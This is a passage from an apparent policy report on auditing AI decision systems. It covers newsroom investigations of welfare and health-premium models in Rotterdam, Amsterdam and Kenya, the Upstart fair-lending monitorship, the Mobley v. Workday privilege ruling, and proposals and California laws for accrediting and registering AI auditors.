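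They also found a likely source of error. Age influenced the score more than any other input, and the model tended to rate young people as risky, but its training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

Reporters traced some of the people the model had flagged. One was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two. The city had investigated her repeatedly and found that she had done nothing wrong. She described how the investigations had harmed her health.

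The reporters could not calculate false positive rates, as ProPublica had for COMPAS, or rule out that some high-scoring groups broke the rules more often, because the records did not show who had committed fraud. Their claims about accuracy are also slightly inconsistent. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told them the model was "essentially random guessing", but according to the city's documents, it was 50% better than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule. A 50% improvement would raise that to about 32%, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for searching someone's home.

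Rotterdam accepted the findings on bias and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had already stopped using the model in 2021. According to a story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, it did so after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. Official auditors had therefore identified the main problem before the reporters, who added measurements and accounts from people the city had investigated.

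### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam was building its own model to select welfare applications for investigation, and had tried hard to make it fair. Lighthouse Reports requested the documents and code in early 2023, and the city complied at once. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, which Lighthouse Reports published in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, examined whether the city had succeeded.

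The model used 15 inputs, none of which directly recorded sex, nationality or ethnicity. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests for the city to run and received only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the city's first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
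| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that the burden of needless investigations should fall evenly.

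To correct the imbalance, Amsterdam's engineers retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not. On the city's test data, this almost removed the gap. But when the city tried the new version on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The city ended up with more investigations and was barely better at choosing whom to investigate. In November 2023, it announced that it was shelving the project.

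Lighthouse Reports attributes part of the difficulty to the fairness trade-off, but overstates it by writing that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The proofs show only that a model usually can't satisfy certain definitions all at once. A more accurate model could narrow the gaps in both false positive rates and the reliability of flags, even if it closed neither. The trade-off also doesn't explain why the bias changed direction in the pilot, and the reporters found no clear cause for that change.

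The reporters also had to trust the city, which could have supplied false numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Kenya's health insurance premiums

In May 2026 Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published an audit of the model that Kenya's Social Health Authority uses to set health insurance premiums for people without formal jobs. The model predicts a household's income from 43 facts, such as what the roof is made of, and the authority charges 2.75% of the predicted income.

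The authority ignored a records request in August 2025 until Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to respond. It then released the list of inputs and the type of formula, but not the weight given to each input. According to Lighthouse Reports, the reporters estimated the weights themselves. They obtained the national survey of about 17,000 households that the authority had used, fitted the same kind of formula to 80% of the households and tested it on the rest. Academics at three universities reviewed the work.

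The rebuilt model overestimated the financial means of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated those of more than 60% of the richest. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living until she broke her leg. She could not keep up the payments that would have covered her continuing treatment.

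The reporters also obtained an unpublished report that the consultancy IDinsight had written for the authority just before the system's launch in 2024. In it, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The report indicates that the authority had a warning, which no test of the model could have established. The reporters tested the changes IDinsight recommended and found that they made the predictions worse. The share of low-income households placed in the correct band fell from 54% to 47%.

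A rebuilt model may differ from the original, because the authority could have taken steps it didn't disclose. The pattern is still very likely to be real, since this kind of formula tends to pull predictions towards the average. That tendency also makes the choice of standard important. The audit compared the premiums with what each household should have paid if its means were known exactly. It did not test whether the poorest would do better under a flat fee, which informal workers in the previous scheme had paid. After publication, the authority defended its method as "a globally recognised best practice", according to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after expose*.

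### The case against certifying reporters

The Rotterdam case is a good test of the proposal to certify journalists as auditors. A certified reporter might have received the record of who had committed fraud, which was the information the team lacked most. But a certified auditor would probably have had to give up the records that the city released by accident. A reporter who wrote about evidence of corruption found in the data could also lose the certificate, because this could count as misuse of the auditee's data under the rules that Raji and colleagues suggest.

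A certified auditor usually works within a scope set in advance. If the agreed standard for COMPAS had been calibration, an auditor might not have reported the false positive rates. ProPublica was free to examine those rates, and its decision to do so started a debate that changed how researchers think about fairness.

Giving the auditee a chance to respond is less of a problem, because reporters normally do so already. Rotterdam replied in detail, and the Kenyan authority received questions before publication but did not answer them. It becomes a problem if the auditee can delay or edit the findings. Raji and colleagues oppose such control and propose a register of audit results. They would allow the register to hold only summaries, but a reporter needs to publish enough detail for readers to judge the evidence.

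Supervision could also put sources at risk. Someone has to check certified auditors' work, which normally means inspecting their files. Raji and colleagues note that in food safety, the FDA can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who refuses to show it records. A certified reporter under a similar rule might have to choose between keeping the certificate and keeping a promise of anonymity to a source.

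State recognition raises a broader concern about press freedom. In 1985 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that Costa Rica could not require journalists to belong to a professional association, reasoning that journalism, unlike law or medicine, is itself an exercise of free expression. Even optional recognition can give officials leverage. In February 2025 the White House barred Associated Press reporters from some events because the agency kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico". The danger is greater for audits of AI systems used by public bodies, such as COMPAS and the Dutch and Kenyan models, because a state that certified reporters could end up deciding who was qualified to investigate it.

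### Certification for access only, and partnerships

Certification could be voluntary for reporters, who would need it only to examine protected data, not to request records, interview people or publish. A professional body, rather than a ministry, could issue it and inspect how a reporter had stored the data without seeing any other notes. Whether a state's registration rules would cover reporters depends on how those rules define an auditor.

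This would remove most of the threat to press freedom, but officials might start refusing ordinary requests and telling reporters to get certified. They might also dismiss stories by uncertified reporters. A law could reduce the first risk by stating that certification does not limit anyone's existing right to information.

Another option is to certify a partner, such as a university laboratory, instead of the reporters. The laboratory would hold the protected data, run the tests that reporters designed and return totals that identified nobody. Amsterdam did something similar, but the city ran the tests on its own model. With an independent laboratory, reporters would not have to trust the auditee's calculations, although somebody would still have to check that the auditee had supplied the right data. Reporters would keep their sources and notes to themselves, and the agreement could guarantee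 their right to publish the results and report any refusal to cooperate.

Partnerships of this kind seem to suit journalism better than personal certificates do, but they are slow. The reporters' tests in Amsterdam took eight months. Partnerships also make accidental discoveries less likely, because reporters who never see the records can find only what they think to ask about. That would be a minor drawback for a private company's hiring tool, since reporters rarely see such records now.

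## How law firms audit AI systems

Lawyers often see private company records that reporters rarely see. A company shares its records with lawyers to get legal advice, and a court can order it to hand over records in a lawsuit. The evidence a law firm gets, and who learns the results, depends on its client.

### Adviser, opponent and monitor

| Role | Client | How the firm gets evidence | Who sees the results |
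|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The company whose system it assesses | The company provides it under contract | The company, unless it chooses to share them |
| Opponent | People who say the system harmed them | A court can order the company and others to disclose it | The court and both sides, and the public if the judge doesn't seal them |
| Monitor | No ordinary client, since a court or the parties to an agreement appoint it | The company gives the access it has agreed to | The parties, and the public if the agreement says so |

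A law firm can take different roles in different cases, so readers can infer little about an audit's independence from the firm's name. Birhane and colleagues class any auditor under contract to the audited company as internal, which groups a monitor that publishes its findings with an adviser who shows them only to the company.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online lending platform. Its AI model predicts whether applicants will default or repay early, and partner banks use the predictions to decide whom to lend to and at what rate. The model has used more than 1,500 variables, including which university an applicant attended.

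In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, published a test of Upstart's online quotes. The group requested a $30,000 loan for the same 24-year-old graduate several times, changing only the university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that about half of the price differences arose because its model and the person's credit report had changed during the test. The group disagreed, and nobody outside the company could determine who was right.

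The group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then objected that Upstart sorted universities mainly by students' test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. Upstart switched to sorting by graduates' incomes and adjusted the figures so that universities with mostly minority students ranked equally with others on average.

In December 2020 Upstart and the two organisations appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of its four public reports, sets out the terms. The firm would test the model, recommend changes and publish its general findings. Upstart agreed to adopt the recommendations for the duration of the arrangement. The firm brought in Sentrana, an AI company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin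 for the technical work.

Upstart supplied data on applicants and borrowers, along with its pricing software. Lenders usually don't know an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage, so Upstart also supplied estimates of race based on surnames and addresses, and of sex based on first names. Upstart used the same estimates in its own tests, so any errors in them would have affected the monitor's results too.

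### Testing for disparities and fairer models

The monitor compared approval rates using a standard measure:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.85. Relman Colfax, the monitor, investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 and chance was an unlikely explanation. In its second report, published in November 2021, it found that only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet its threshold for investigating further. The firm found no evidence that any single variable stood in for race, but it couldn't rule out that the model combined several variables to the same effect.

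A low ratio doesn't prove that a lender has broken the law. The monitor read US lending law as allowing a model that disadvantages a group if the model meets a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory alternative would reasonably meet that need as well. Its specialists therefore tried to build a less discriminatory alternative by removing different combinations of variables, adjusting the training settings and retraining the model. They measured the accuracy and approval rates of each version.

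The third report, which Relman Colfax published in September 2022, focused on two alternatives. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, whose formula is confidential.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
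| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The monitor was willing to accept an increase of up to 10 points, so it favoured Model 2, which predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, 21 months into the agreement, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

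### Where Upstart and the monitor disagreed

Upstart rejected the monitor's way of deciding whether an alternative model was accurate enough. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a company tests two models on five batches of past loans, some harder to predict than others. The current model's error scores are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the alternative's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125.

Upstart's method compares the models on each batch, and the alternative model fails because it is 5 points worse every time. The monitor's method estimates how much the current model's average of 100 might vary if the company used different batches. The standard error is about 7 points, so the alternative model passes, since its average of 105 is within the range the company already tolerates.

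Upstart's method is better at showing which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters in practice. The monitor had some evidence that it might not. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than the baseline model on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor was cautious about this result, partly because it had chosen the variables using data from that later period.

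The monitor's method also has a weakness. Its 10-point limit came from testing on five batches, and testing on 15 would have lowered it to about 5 points. A company that measured its model more precisely would therefore have to accept fewer alternatives, even though its business needs were the same.

The profit estimates address those needs more directly, and a 3.6% loss could matter to the investors Upstart relies on. But the estimates depend on Upstart's current model being correct, and the model appeared to overestimate defaults in the monitor's tests.

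Upstart had promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but the agreement referred to alternatives that "maintain the model's predictiveness", and the two sides never agreed on what that required. In its final report in March 2024, Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative had to be exactly as predictive as the original, lenders would rarely adopt one and testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said it had found another way to make its model fairer without making it less accurate, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* The monitor did not verify the new technique.

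Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It improved its testing before each model update and now looks for alternatives whenever a group's ratio is significantly below 0.90. The monitorship also made public a disparity that outsiders could not have measured. But protecting Upstart's confidential information made the work much slower than a company's internal tests or a regulator's confidential ones.

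### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruitment software, and more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminated against applicants because of their race, age and disability. No monitor has tested these tools under an agreement like Upstart's, so Mobley's lawyers have had to ask the court for evidence.

On 29 May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused two of the plaintiffs' main requests. She ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests secret because they were part of its lawyers' advice, and that it did not have to produce data on people who had applied for jobs with its customers. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday's contracts make this data the customers' property, so the plaintiffs may have to demand it from each employer. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On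 AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some employers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead.

The judge ordered Workday to hand over demographic records it keeps for federal regulators, because Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring. Those records may show whom Workday hired, but they probably don't show how the software scored each applicant.

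The case has revealed roughly what the tools do. One compares an applicant's CV with the job advertisement, another measures how well the application fits the post, and a third finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday also stated in the case that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period. But after more than three years, the public still doesn't know whether the tools discriminate.

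The plaintiffs suing Workday have won several rulings about who can sue and on what grounds. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people aged 40 and over join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 it allowed claims under California law to proceed, and in July it refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and not to let other applicants sue as a class. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored the people in the age group, and that each customer chooses which features to use and how to set them up. The best evidence on both points is probably in the applicant data that the plaintiffs couldn't get from Workday. The hearing on the class action is due in March 2027,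 according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Private lawsuits may become more important in the United States because federal agencies are doing less of this work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, supported Mobley early in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop pursuing cases based on a practice's unequal effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Lawsuits can lead to outside testing, as when Facebook settled with fair-housing groups, but a settlement can also end a case before the public sees the evidence.

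### How a company keeps an audit privileged

In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer if their purpose is legal advice. A company can try to bring a bias test under this protection as follows:

1. It asks its lawyers whether a hiring tool complies with discrimination law.
2. The lawyers choose the data and direct the engineers or statisticians who run the test.
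3. The results go only to the lawyers and to employees who need the legal advice.
4. If someone sues and asks for the results, the company refuses, claiming privilege.
5. A judge decides whether the test really was for legal advice. If it was, the company can keep the results secret unless it gives up the privilege, for example by using them in its defence.

Judge Beeler accepted Workday's claim of privilege because its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but she decided that merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive it.

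The main argument for privilege is that it encourages candour. An engineer who writes that a tool rejects too many older applicants may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. Without privilege, the company might avoid testing the tool or ask for a vague report. Privilege lets the engineer be blunt and the company fix the problem. But the company could also do nothing, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

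Privilege also lets a company take credit for testing without revealing the results. Customers can read that Workday tests for bias, but rejected applicants can't find out what the tests showed. The ruling gives companies a reason to withhold results from regulators too, since sharing them could weaken a later claim of privilege. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend putting lawyers in charge of bias testing to preserve privilege.

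This protection is limited because other courts don't have to follow the ruling and privilege doesn't normally cover the underlying facts. PYMNTS, summarising an article by another law firm, reports that Workday had to produce historical data behind its tests, but Maatman and colleagues say that the data Workday's lawyers selected was protected. Both accounts could be right if Workday had to provide the original records but not its lawyers' selection from them.

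Lawmakers can also make secrecy conditional. Since 1996, US credit law has let lenders keep certain voluntary discrimination tests private if they correct any likely violations they find. A similar rule for hiring tools would preserve some of the candour that secrecy allows and give companies a reason to act on the results.

### Whether to certify law firms

Raji and colleagues included law firms among the groups that should be able to qualify as auditors. The Upstart case shows why legal knowledge is useful, since how much accuracy a lender must give up to treat applicants more fairly is partly a legal question. Lawyers also have experience handling confidential material, and they can lose their licence for serious misconduct.

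Lawyers' confidentiality rules can conflict with an auditor's duty to report what it finds. American lawyers generally may not reveal information about a client's case without the client's consent. Most states allow exceptions, such as disclosure to prevent death or serious injury. This exception might cover an AI model that helps people make weapons, but probably not a biased hiring tool. A lawyer who warned job applicants about a client's tool could therefore face discipline.

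Lawyers for people who say a system harmed them have the opposite loyalty. They have good reason to look for problems, but their job is to argue their clients' case, and they may accept a settlement that keeps the evidence secret if it benefits those clients. They are better seen as outside investigators. Certification would help them little because they get access to evidence through the court.

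The monitor's role best suits an independent auditor. Relman Colfax reported to both the company and its critics, and didn't have to argue for either. But this kind of monitor depends on the company's consent, and the firm suspected that many other companies would have refused to share similar information.

Certifying a law firm would also do little to establish whether the people who run its tests are qualified. Relman Colfax relied on outside specialists for much of the technical work, so a certifying body would need to assess the whole team for each audit.

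Even a monitor might go easy on a company that could hire it later, and a disclosure rule would help others judge that risk. Before starting, the law firm should publish who appointed it, who pays it, who can dismiss it, and what other work it has done for the company or its critics. Afterwards it should publish its main results, what the company withheld, and any recommendations the company rejected. The Upstart reports explained both sides of the dispute, but the public versions left out many of the exact test results.

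The company should also have to agree in advance that the auditor is not acting as its lawyer and that privilege won't cover the findings. Otherwise it could wait for the results and, if they were bad, try to keep them secret by calling the audit legal advice.

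## How auditors are accredited, registered and struck off

Raji and colleagues recommended accreditation but did not design a scheme. Accreditation schemes have existed for decades in fields such as product testing, and a scheme for AI auditors would probably borrow most of their steps. The requirements at each step would largely determine whether public-interest groups, newsrooms and law firms could qualify.

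### An applicant's path through a scheme

Suppose a non-profit with ten staff wants accreditation to test hiring tools for bias. The accreditor, which might be a professional body or a government agency, first checks whether the group is eligible. Applicants usually have to be legal entities and may need insurance in case they wrongly criticise a product. An informal group of volunteers would probably fail this check.

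The group then has to prove its competence. It sends the accreditor its staff's qualifications, its written methods and some past reports. A careful accreditor also watches the staff do an audit or gives them a test with known answers, because documents don't show how well they work in practice. For example, it could supply a set of hiring tools, five of them biased, and require the group to find at least four. An auditor who catches 90% of biased tools would pass 92% of the time, but one who catches only half would still pass 19% of the time. With ten biased tools and a pass mark of eight, the weaker auditor would pass about 5% of the time and the better one 93%. The set should also include fair tools, or an applicant could pass by calling every tool biased.

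The group then makes a declaration of independence, listing its funders, its clients and any other ties to companies it might audit. For a commercial firm, the main worry is usually consulting work for the auditee. A non-profit might instead have a grant from a technology company or a lawsuit against one, and a rule that covers only money would miss the lawsuit.

If the group passes, the accreditor approves it for a defined scope of work, which might include bias tests of hiring tools but not cyberattack tests of frontier models. The accreditor then publishes the group's name, scope and expiry date, so that customers can tell when an auditor is advertising work it isn't approved to do.

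Approval is temporary. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, requires them to assess each auditor they accredit at least every two years and to reassess it fully at least every five. A frontier developer that releases four models a year would release eight in two years, so an auditor's methods could be out of date long before the next assessment.

Between reviews, the accreditor relies on complaints. A company might dispute a finding, or one of the auditor's employees might report that colleagues had skipped tests. The accreditor asks for the audit file and hears the auditor's side. For a minor fault, it may set a deadline to fix it. For a serious one, it can suspend the auditor or withdraw the accreditation, and the auditor can normally appeal. If the accreditor strikes an auditor off, it also has to decide whether that auditor's earlier approvals still count.

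### Evidence on training, standards and licensing

There is reasonable evidence that training improves audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories and found that teams with less training or experience reported fewer violations. However, the study could not establish how many violations each factory really had, and companies may not have assigned their teams at random.

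Daniel Ho, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had earlier run an experiment that avoided the second problem. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) describes how the health department for Seattle and King County randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to a programme of joint visits. For about four months, pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together, scored them separately and discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time, and the department used the disagreements to write clearer guidance. In more than 28,000 ordinary inspections, the programme increased recorded violations by 17–19%, and inspectors' results seemed to become more consistent.

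Both studies support training, and the experiment also supports clear standards, but neither tested accreditation. The inspectors had a settled health code to interpret, while AI auditors mostly lack an equivalent. An AI scheme could copy the joint visits by having two accredited auditors test the same system separately and compare their results.

The evidence on licensing is mixed. *Occupational Licensing*, a 2015 report from the Obama White House, found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it reviewed, but with higher prices in nine of 11. Blair and Chung estimated in 2019 that licensing reduces the supply of workers in an occupation by 17–27% on average, which supports Raji and colleagues' premise about supply.

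The study closest to auditing is Barrios (2022), which examined what happened when American states began to require about five years of higher education, instead of four, for an accountant's licence. Fewer people entered the profession, and those who did were no better by the available measures. This shows that a stricter requirement may add little to an existing licence, but the study didn't test whether accountants would be just as good with no licence at all.

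Licensing has sometimes worked well. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by about 7%. A licence seems most likely to help when many practitioners are poorly trained and their clients can't tell. That may be true of AI auditing, but the field is also short of experts, and licensing would probably worsen the shortage.

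### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 creates a voluntary status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish requirements for IVOs. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

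The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These procedures must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. No company has to hire an IVO, and the law sets no deadline for designating the first one.

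The working groups that will advise the agency on standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency need only consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", so the groups most likely to speak for job applicants and borrowers have a weaker claim to a seat than the companies' engineers.

AB 1405 gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to open a register of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without being on it, which makes registration in effect a licence. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires little more than contact details, the California laws under which the auditor works, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an outline of the auditor's procedures. There is no exam or minimum experience requirement, so almost anyone who completes the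 form and pays the fee could register.

Once registered, auditors must use recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, put together teams with the necessary skills and keep records for ten years. Their reports must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. They can't audit their own work. Nobody may negotiate a job with the auditee during an audit, or audit work for which they had material responsibility as the auditee's employee in the previous 12 months. The agency can add professional standards, including on competence.

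Legislators weakened some of the rules before enacting the law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for a year after an audit and required them to publish their procedures in enough detail for others to judge them. The enacted law has neither rule, and it lets auditors redact trade secrets from their procedures.

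Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may then investigate, and after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, it can strike the auditor off and refer the case to the state's attorney general. The state treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules as meeting AB 1405's requirements on independence and most of those on reports, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates violations by accountants in good standing. Lawyers have no equivalent arrangement, although they too have a professional regulator.

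Fees could keep small groups out. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the scheme in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a non-profit with ten staff probably couldn't. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme and provides no discount for non-profits.

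### Who counts as an AI auditor

AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party". SB 813 also lists non-profits and academic institutions. The difference probably matters little, because most American non-profits are corporations, and the general definition of "person" in California's Government Code includes associations and other organisations. Law firms are normally partnerships or corporations, so they can qualify under both.

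The independence rules would restrict law firms more than the definition does. They would probably rule out a company's own lawyers and its opponents' lawyers, but not a monitor such as Relman Colfax.

Neither law defines "on behalf of a third party". The phrase most naturally means that the auditor works for someone else, such as a developer or a customer. ProPublica tested COMPAS for its own story, so on this reading it was not acting as an AI auditor. A university laboratory that ran the same tests at a newspaper's request might count as one.

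That doesn't settle whether reporters can keep working without registering, because the ban in AB 1405 applies to any "person", including those who don't meet the definition of an AI auditor. The answer depends mainly on what counts as a covered audit.

### What counts as a covered audit

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company has put in place for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law, but neither defines "audit" itself. The table applies the definition to some examples.

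| Work done in California after 2028 | Covered audit? |
|---|---|
| A firm checks for a developer whether it follows the safety framework that state law requires | Yes |
| Researchers buy pairs of job ads and compare who sees them | Very unlikely |
| A newsroom compares risk scores with public arrest records | Very unlikely |
| A campaign group uses leaked files to judge whether a developer followed its required safety framework | Unclear |
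| A law firm advises an employer in confidence on whether its bias controls meet state law | Unclear |
| A company's own staff check its controls | Yes, on a literal reading |

Most outside investigations by journalists and campaigners have tested what a system produces, so they would fall outside AB 1405's definition. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which supported the laws, overstates the bill by describing it as a ban on all unregistered AI audits. Even a commercial firm could, without registering, sell a test of how often a chatbot gets facts wrong.

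A campaign group with leaked files is harder to classify. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A group that used a developer's internal records to check whether it had followed its framework would be assessing controls that state law requires, and AB 1405 has no exemption for journalists, researchers or campaigners.

There are good reasons to think the group would be safe. The words "offer" and "sell" suggest that legislators had a commercial service in mind. A court would also probably avoid a reading that required people to register with the state before publishing criticism, because that would raise serious First Amendment problems. The literal reading is absurd too, because it would stop a company's internal auditors from checking the company's compliance. They couldn't register, since they don't work for a third party.

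Enforcement against unregistered people also looks weak. AB 1405 sets out how the agency investigates and removes registered auditors, but provides no penalty for anyone else. The attorney general could perhaps use California's general law against unlawful business practices, though that law fits a consultancy better than a newspaper. For a small group, a threatening letter from a company's lawyers is a greater danger than state enforcement. The agency can write regulations to carry out the law, and a regulation that excluded journalism and unpaid research would remove most of the doubt before the ban begins.

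If the confidential advice of the law firm in the table counted as a covered audit, the firm would have to register and be independent of its own client, so law firms will probably avoid calling such work an audit. Since the law doesn't define "audit", a company could also keep other compliance checks away from registered auditors by not calling them audits.

An earlier version of the definition was much clearer. According to the Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis, it covered only audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to do. No such statute existed at the time, so nobody would have needed to register. The enacted definition also covers audits that companies commission voluntarily, which makes the register more useful but its limits less clear.

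### Arguments over the California laws

Supporters mainly argue that audits can't become routine until companies can find and judge auditors. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Judiciary Committee that a register would help businesses that had never commissioned an audit. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment firm, called the two bills a "thoughtful and durable framework".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists earlier bills that would have required AI audits, including the bill that became the state's frontier AI law of 2025. None became law with that requirement intact. The committee attributed this to the lack of rules on who may audit and how, rather than to a lack of interest in auditing. Industry groups wrote in 2025 that the supply of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent".

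The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade body whose members include OpenAI and Workday, opposed SB 813. It argued that the state should decide which uses of AI need an audit before it designates auditors. It also objected that the law requires no minimum experience, record of similar work, accreditation from a recognised body or independent check of an applicant's methods. It wanted California to rely on international standards. TechNet, another trade group, pointed to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and warned of conflicting rules.

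The two sides also disagreed about lawsuits. Under SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI system harmed someone may consider that the system was audited against a standard "identified" under the law. The Business Software Alliance complained that nobody had explained how a standard becomes identified, and predicted that companies would feel forced to buy audits to defend themselves. The original 2025 bill favoured companies much more. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, giving developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

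The objection about qualifications is the most convincing. The agency has to consider four criteria, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. The agency could still set strict minimums before 2028. The Alliance's remedies have a drawback, however. Hardly anyone has a long record of auditing AI, so a rule requiring one would favour large consultancies over new non-profits.

The objection that California acted too early is weaker. When legislators tried to require audits first, opponents replied that there were no qualified auditors. If the state must also wait until audits are required before it creates a system for recognising auditors, it can't start on either.

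In late amendments on 24 August, legislators removed a planned commission that would have written two levels of safety standards, so each IVO will now propose its own benchmarks and methods. Two IVOs could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, with no state standard for deciding which was right. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the resulting framework as voluntary and flexible. Opposition faded, and the final version passed the assembly by 67 votes to six, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

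### Virginia's study of licensing

The original version of Virginia's HB 797 would have had the Virginia Information Technologies Agency license IVOs with help from an advisory board, according to VPAP (2026), a non-profit that tracks the state's politics. Legislators decided instead to have the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises them, study licensing first.

The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required the commission to consider how serious AI's risks are, whether anyone can measure them, how other states check AI systems and what a scheme would cost. If the commission favoured a scheme, it also had to examine whether licensing was feasible and whether the technology agency could run it. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

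Two weeks before the deadline, a state watchdog found that the agency was falling short in overseeing AI, with unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). An agency that struggles to write such guidance may also struggle to judge whether an applicant's methods are sound.

### European and British approaches

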